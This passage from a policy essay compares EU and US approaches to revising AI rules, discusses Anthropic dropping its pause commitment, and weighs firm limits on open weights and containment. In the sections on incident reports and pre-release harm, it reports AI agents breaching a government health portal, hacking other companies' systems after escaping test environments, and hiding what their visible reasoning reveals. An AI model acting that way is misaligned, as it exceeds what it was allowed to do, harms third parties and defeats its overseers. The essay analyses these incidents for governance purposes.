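| Embedded evaluators | Managers who have to answer their findings | To check companies' safety claims | Expertise, and a contract with the company |
| Adoption of open-weight models | Officials who may later want to restrict them | To save money and customise products | None |

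The last arrangement fails the test, as the waiting game in nanotechnology did, because no company has a duty to use a Chinese model. It is better described as lock-in, though it may still limit a future government more than the accord limits its six signatories.

### How the EU can revise its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that has been in force since August 2024. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that the Act will be difficult to amend but that officials can change important parts of it in other ways.

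One adjustable part of the Act is a threshold for computing power. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can change this number through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

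The threshold needs this flexibility because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later using only 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* therefore recommends using computing power only as an initial screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and authority to update the criteria.

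The Act leaves the details of what these developers must do to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Officials can update the code without amending the Act.

The Act also requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes. National authorities must report each year on what they learned there, including any reasons to revise the Act. These reports at least provide a way for the results to reach the people who write the rules, something the financial sandbox studies did not examine. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year.

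The largest revision so far used none of these mechanisms. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to face strict duties from August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

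### The two systems on seven dimensions

Hopkins and colleagues designed their seven dimensions for policies that support an industry, so applying them to AI regulation requires some adjustments. Money is a poor measure of what a regulator commits, so the fourth row below covers legal powers and staff. In the second row, broad coverage counts as tentative, as it does in their discussion of cases. The grades in the American column cover the order and the voluntary framework but not the export controls.

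| Dimension | EU AI Act | US framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Definitive: it covers uses, products, models and testing | Tentative: it covers review and early access before release |
| Where is the target? | More tentative than definitive: it applies to all sectors, but the main duties fall on listed uses and large models | Definitive: it covers only a few closed models |
| How does the process work? | More definitive than tentative: officials can change thresholds and codes, but not the main duties | Tentative: officials can change the tests and thresholds at any time |
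| How much does the state commit? | Definitive: new authorities can impose large fines | More tentative than definitive: participation is voluntary, and agencies use existing budgets |
| When does it apply? | Definitive: it has no end date, and ending it would take new legislation | More tentative than definitive: it has no end date, but a president can revoke it in a day |
| Which goals? | Definitive: the law protects health, safety and fundamental rights | More tentative than definitive: it aims at innovation and security, without clearly defining the risks |
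| Who takes part in designing it? | Tentative: legislators and officials consulted widely | Definitive: officials and a few companies met in private |

The American framework is the more tentative of the two on every dimension except coverage and participation. Adding the export controls would make the state's commitment much more definitive, since the government could then remove a product from the market overnight.

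The grades do not show which government is learning more. NSA officials may be revising their classified threshold carefully as results come in or changing it for convenience, and outsiders cannot tell which. A company that disagrees with the EU's threshold can at least read it and argue for a different one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law.

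### Planned revision and other kinds of change

A change counts as planned revision if the original rule specified who would reconsider it and what date or evidence would prompt the review. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act qualifies because the Act requires the Commission to adjust it when technology changes. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties does not qualify. It responded to evidence that standards bodies and companies were unprepared, not to evidence about whether the systems were harmful.

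The Commission's original proposal was closer to planned revision. The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Legislators removed that condition and made those dates fixed. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing unclear duties and amending the law a second time.

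The United States is an example of political reversal. President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave agencies a lot of discretion, which *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* lists among the order's means of adapting. That discretion made no difference in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the whole order on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he rescinded. The June 2026 order did respond to evidence, because Mythos had shown what the new models could do. But no rule had required officials to look for such evidence, and they had lost 17 months in which they could have built on the earlier work.

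The export controls changed even faster. Officials imposed and lifted them within 18 days and never publicly explained what had persuaded them either time. If another model raises the same concern, its developer will have little idea which safeguards would satisfy the government.

Companies can also weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It instead promised regular public reports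 on risk and a published plan for improving safety.

Critics were not persuaded. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. By late November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

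Part of Anthropic's change looks like learning. Nobody knew in 2023 how ambiguous the tests would be, and it makes sense to revise a threshold that people cannot measure. The argument about competitors is different, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals keep going. Anthropic had foreseen this problem, and a 2024 version of the policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

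Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would do more harm than good. If so, the original promise was a mistake, and keeping it would not have made anyone safer. But the company itself decided whether to drop the promise, and it stood to gain commercially from doing so. An outside panel could have made the decision more credible. A law binding every developer in its jurisdiction would have removed much of the argument about competitors, though not the part about developers abroad.

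### What maps of AI can see

An analyst could map AI from publications and patents the way Rotolo and colleagues mapped RNA interference. The maps would show which universities study AI, which scientific fields use it and perhaps which companies build on open models. They would miss much of the work that regulators most need to know about, because a company that stopped publishing its methods would gradually disappear from the maps just as it became more important. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they had released.

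Data on computing power can fill some of the gap, because training a large model requires chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train its models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, so most of the 2026 models fall below the threshold if the state counts operations in the same way.

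Incident reports show what has gone wrong, but they currently depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. By mid-October, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running software. One OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. Because companies choose what to disclose, a map of reported incidents could easily make the most candid company look like the most dangerous one. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

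Evaluations come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know about a model's capabilities and behavior. But the NSA's results are classified, and companies can redact some of what embedded evaluators write. The tests may also be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee, partly because they could better control what their visible reasoning revealed.

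Policy texts are much easier to collect. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) map how the goals in national AI strategies connect to the measures meant to achieve them. They find that strategies often link economic goals firmly to funding but often lack regulation to match their ethical goals. They describe their sample only as "15–20" strategies, so the analysis would be hard to repeat exactly.

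Maps of policy texts are a poor guide to de facto governance. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records the June order in its entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. An analyst who classified the United States from the order's text would find a voluntary scheme and a clause disclaiming licensing. Because the data would not include the unpublished framework or the private requests to OpenAI, the map would show nearly the opposite of what Conner describes.

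A confidential register of the strongest models could help with several of these problems. Developers would report each model's computing power, test results, serious incidents and internal uses, whether or not they planned to release it. The regulator could publish totals and give embedded evaluators the full entries to check. Large developers must already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials would need to refuse incomplete answers from the start, which France did not do with its register of nanomaterials.

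### Where firm limits make sense

Some mistakes with AI are fairly easy to reverse. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled, and it began restoring access less than three weeks later. The withdrawal did considerable harm to the company and its customers, but a provisional decision about a model hosted this way can still be revised.

Developers cannot undo the publication of a model's weights in this way because, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out, they then lose control of the model. Suppose that one in 20 new open-weight models has a seriously dangerous ability and that tests detect it 80% of the time. One release in 100 would then be dangerous and undetected. After 20 releases, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one such model was permanently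 available. If the models stayed on the developer's computers, tests would miss dangerous abilities just as often, but the developer could withdraw a model once someone noticed the problem.

American policy currently gives open models less scrutiny, even though their release is less reversible. The August framework excludes them, although officials told companies they were considering including them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. A firm rule requiring developers to test a powerful model before publishing its weights would address this more directly than another review date.

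Such a rule would have drawbacks for small companies and researchers, who rely on open models because they can inspect and adapt them. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, and might even push more American companies towards Chinese models. It would also do little good if equally dangerous models were already available to download. The rule could therefore firmly require testing but leave the level of ability that blocks a release open to revision, raising it as defences improved or similar models became common.

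Harm can also happen before a model is released. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked into other companies' systems, in some cases after escaping from test environments. A review just before launch comes too late to prevent this. Yet officials have reportedly encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible. In Europe, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts testing before release outside the AI Act.

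This is a good reason for firm rules on containment during training and testing. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a decision it made after a research model gained some access in September. The precaution is sensible, but OpenAI could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A legal requirement would be harder to drop and would also apply to competitors. It would probably slow some research, particularly on agents meant to use the internet, so regulators might allow exceptions for weaker models or closely supervised tests.

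Firm limits also give officials power they can abuse. Conner imagines an administration that lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic objected to the June directive but supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

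The default could depend on whether a release can be reversed. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, an emergency restriction could lapse after 30 days unless officials gave a court their evidence. A developer who wanted to release open weights would have to wait until testing was complete, but the regulator would have a deadline, and the developer could appeal if the regulator took too long.
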